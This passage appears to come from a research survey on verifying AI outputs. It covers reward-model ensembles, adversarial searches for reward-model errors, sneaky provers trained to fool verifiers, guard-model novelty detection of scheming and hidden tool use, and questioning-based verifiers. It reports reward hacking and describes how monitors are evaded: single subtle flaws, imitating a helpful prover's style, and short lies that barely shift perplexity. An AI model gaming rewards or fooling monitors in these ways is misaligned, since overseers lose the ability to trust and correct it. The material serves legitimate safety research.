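The ensembles improved the prover's answers. When the largest reward models picked the best summary from a batch, a single model's choice beat the original system's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared their pre-training reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pre-trained separately reached 90%. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as also subtracting their standard deviation, so much of the benefit may have come from cancelling out individual models' mistakes, and little from penalising disagreement.

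Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't end it. In the dialogue task, a prover trained against an ensemble learned to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the human-rated answers, whether preferred or rejected, had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When rewarded for factual accuracy, the prover wrote short summaries that left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the problem.

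Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. For example, people preferred slightly longer summaries in the summary data, so every member can learn that longer is better and give a high score to a summary far longer than any it has seen. Disagreement between members is then least useful for flagging answers far from the training data, which are the ones a novelty detector most needs to catch.

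Pre-training several language models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, because their members share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights. The ensembles with added weights worked better against reward hacking. But members that share pre-training are more likely to make the same errors.

### Searching for disagreement

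Disagreement can also guide a search for a reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ the second model's, the attacker's reward is

*R*₁ − λ*R*₂ if *R*₁ is above a threshold, and *R*₁ − *C* otherwise.

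The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the constant *C* makes any answer that scores below the threshold a bad choice for the attacker. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 and −2 earns the attacker 21, while one that scores 5 and 2 earns −15. The two reward models differ by 3 points in both cases, but only the first answer is likely to be bad.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two large language models judged a larger set.

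| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Success of ordinary over-training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The reward models made crude errors. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. The last column shows results for a prover trained for three times as long as was useful. Its answers were often still good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary training therefore missed serious errors, and a tester who used it as the only attack would have thought the reward models much safer than they were.

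Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicts quality, using another reward model's scores as the measure of quality. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement was almost no help in finding the bad ones. It was −0.70 for the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much higher. Always subtracting disagreement from the reward therefore mostly adds noise when the answers are familiar, and subtracting it only above a high threshold would make more sense.

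This is weaker support for novelty detection than it first appears, because the search depended heavily on the second model giving an answer a low score. Weighting both scores equally cut success in one test from 93% to 16%. The second model acted as another verifier, and the method found errors where that verifier was right and the target was wrong.

The researchers then retrained the reward model, without human labels, on about 1,000 of the attacker's answers, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked, and a prover could train on the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. The prover's best answers improved only slightly. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. The method can't find errors that both reward models share, and a different attack might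 still succeed against the retrained model.

### Retraining against a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues could find shared errors too, because they had the correct answers to their mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a new prover, instructed to be either helpful or sneaky, against this verifier.

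To test each verifier, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers against it for up to 8,000 steps. When the verifier's pre-training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, two of the three kinds of sneaky prover could still fool it until the fourth round. With a hundredth, none succeeded after the initial round. Verifiers from later rounds also more often ranked a correct solution first when given equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the latest helpful prover.

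A bigger verifier wasn't always better, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they can't rule out that poor training settings were the cause.

The main experiments didn't include a separate novelty detector or let the verifier abstain, so they can't show whether either would have helped. But early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation, and were otherwise sound. That change would make them harder to detect. In a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, people with limited time also found the later solutions harder to judge.

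With one version of the reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in the third round than in the first. The researchers hypothesise that the helpful and sneaky provers had adopted different styles, and that the verifier had learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. A novelty detector could be misled in the same way. It would flag the sneaky prover's style at first, but the prover could get past it by writing like the helpful one.

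### Failures kept out of the training data

Testing novelty detection for text requires failures that the verifier has never seen, but most commercial guard models have been trained on huge collections of known failures. So for their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use as test sets. A language model checked samples of the training data for the excluded failures. It usually reported them in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those reports were wrong.

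Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They used a language model trained on safe conversations, much like the small model in domain certification. The combined monitor adds the guard model's score to λ times the novelty score. They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so they didn't need unfamiliar examples to set it.

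| Unfamiliar failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that bypass safety training | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
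| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

*Share of unsafe conversations caught when 1% of familiar, safe conversations raise a false alarm*

The reported rise from 39% to 45% is an average that includes a test set of familiar failures, 91% of which the guard model caught alone. On the seven unfamiliar sets, using both scores raises the average from 31% to 39%, a useful improvement for little extra computation. In one family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with a novelty detector did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

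The detectors still missed nearly all the insecure code and deception about tools, although the training data contained neither. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a short lie barely changes it. If 5 words out of 500 have a score of 100 and the rest have a score of 10, the average is 10.9. The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem that made dogs look like cats. It is computed from the guard model's activations, which may not reflect differences that didn't matter in the model's training.

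The Mahalanobis detector flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation but hardly reacted to code with security holes. Perplexity raised the average share caught to 43.1% and flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, so it may be better suited to a service with users in many languages. Adding Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's training data removed most of its false alarms. The detector may now also accept harmful Swahili conversations, but the researchers didn't test this.

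An ensemble of five guard models caught 37.1% on average, slightly less than a single model. Its members' scores were too similar for their disagreement to help, as one would expect from Eisenstein and colleagues' results.

Feng and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which was to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. They trained guard models on six of the seven excluded kinds and tested them on the seventh, comparing each model with a group whose members had each learned only one of the six. Learning all six together helped a lot with hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference on most of the other sets. More varied data therefore can't fully replace a way of dealing with unfamiliar failures.

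Nobody in the main experiments optimised against the monitors. Some test prompts came from attacks, but the attackers wrote them to fool chatbots, not these guard models or detectors.

### What a model says about its own confidence

Feng and colleagues also tried asking a language model how certain it was, instead of measuring activations. Adding this stated uncertainty to the guard model's score raised the average share caught to 41.2%, and the combination flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The gain was smaller than with either novelty score, but this method produced far fewer false alarms.

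Stated confidence is also easy to disturb. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly tested two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and checked some results on larger ones. Attacks that changed the wording of a question or the model's instructions cut average confidence by up to 30%. Most of the defences tested didn't help or made matters worse.

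The attacks aimed to lower confidence, which would make a verifier abstain more often than it needs to, so the experiments don't measure how easily a prover could raise confidence in wrong answers. They do show that confidence can stay high when answers change. In one attack on GPT-3.5 with medical questions, 24% of the previously correct answers changed, but average confidence fell only from 97% to 95%, which would have given little signal to a rule that abstains when confidence is low.

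### Verifiers that ask questions

A verifier can also question the prover before deciding whether to abstain. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, borrowed this idea from interactive proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) had trained provers and verifiers for such exchanges. Sedoc and colleagues used existing language models without further training, on multiple-choice questions:

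1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again, for up to 12 turns.
4. The system reports the answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise, it can abstain.

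The tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set. The models came from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Reported with high confidence | Correct among those | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84% | 52% |
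| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 98% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41% | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59% | 31% |

On GPQA Diamond, questioning clearly separated reliable answers from unreliable ones, even when the verifier was weaker than the prover. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a verifier can often notice that one step doesn't follow from another without knowing the answer. It is less able to catch a false statement of fact, because that requires knowing the subject.

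Requiring unanimous answers was more accurate than questioning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times and the system reported only unanimous answers, it reported answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those were right. A stricter form of questioning, in which the verifier had to make at least one challenge, reported answers to 65% of the questions, and 89.9% of those were right, but it used about six model calls per question instead of eight.

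The two methods made different mistakes. Unanimous answers were wrong on 12 questions, and the stricter questioning withheld 8 of those. The questioning let through 13 wrong answers, 9 of which hadn't been unanimous. Requiring answers to pass both tests left 54% of the questions answered, and 96% of those answers were correct. This suggests that a verifier could benefit from combining signals that fail for different reasons, although here the combination still abstained on almost half the questions.

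With the weakest pair of models on Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that the verifier accepted were less often correct than the ones it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues think that Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged claims about subjects it partly recognised and accepted claims it couldn't evaluate at all. A verifier should instead abstain on claims it can't evaluate. They describe this collapse as a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key, but measuring it requires one. A developer without an answer key would see only that the verifier had accepted 31% of the answers.

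The method also assumes an honest prover that defends the answer it judged best. If the prover is instead rewarded for acceptance, and the verifier accepts claims it can't evaluate, training will favour arguments built from such claims. Asking more questions won't help if the verifier can't judge the replies.
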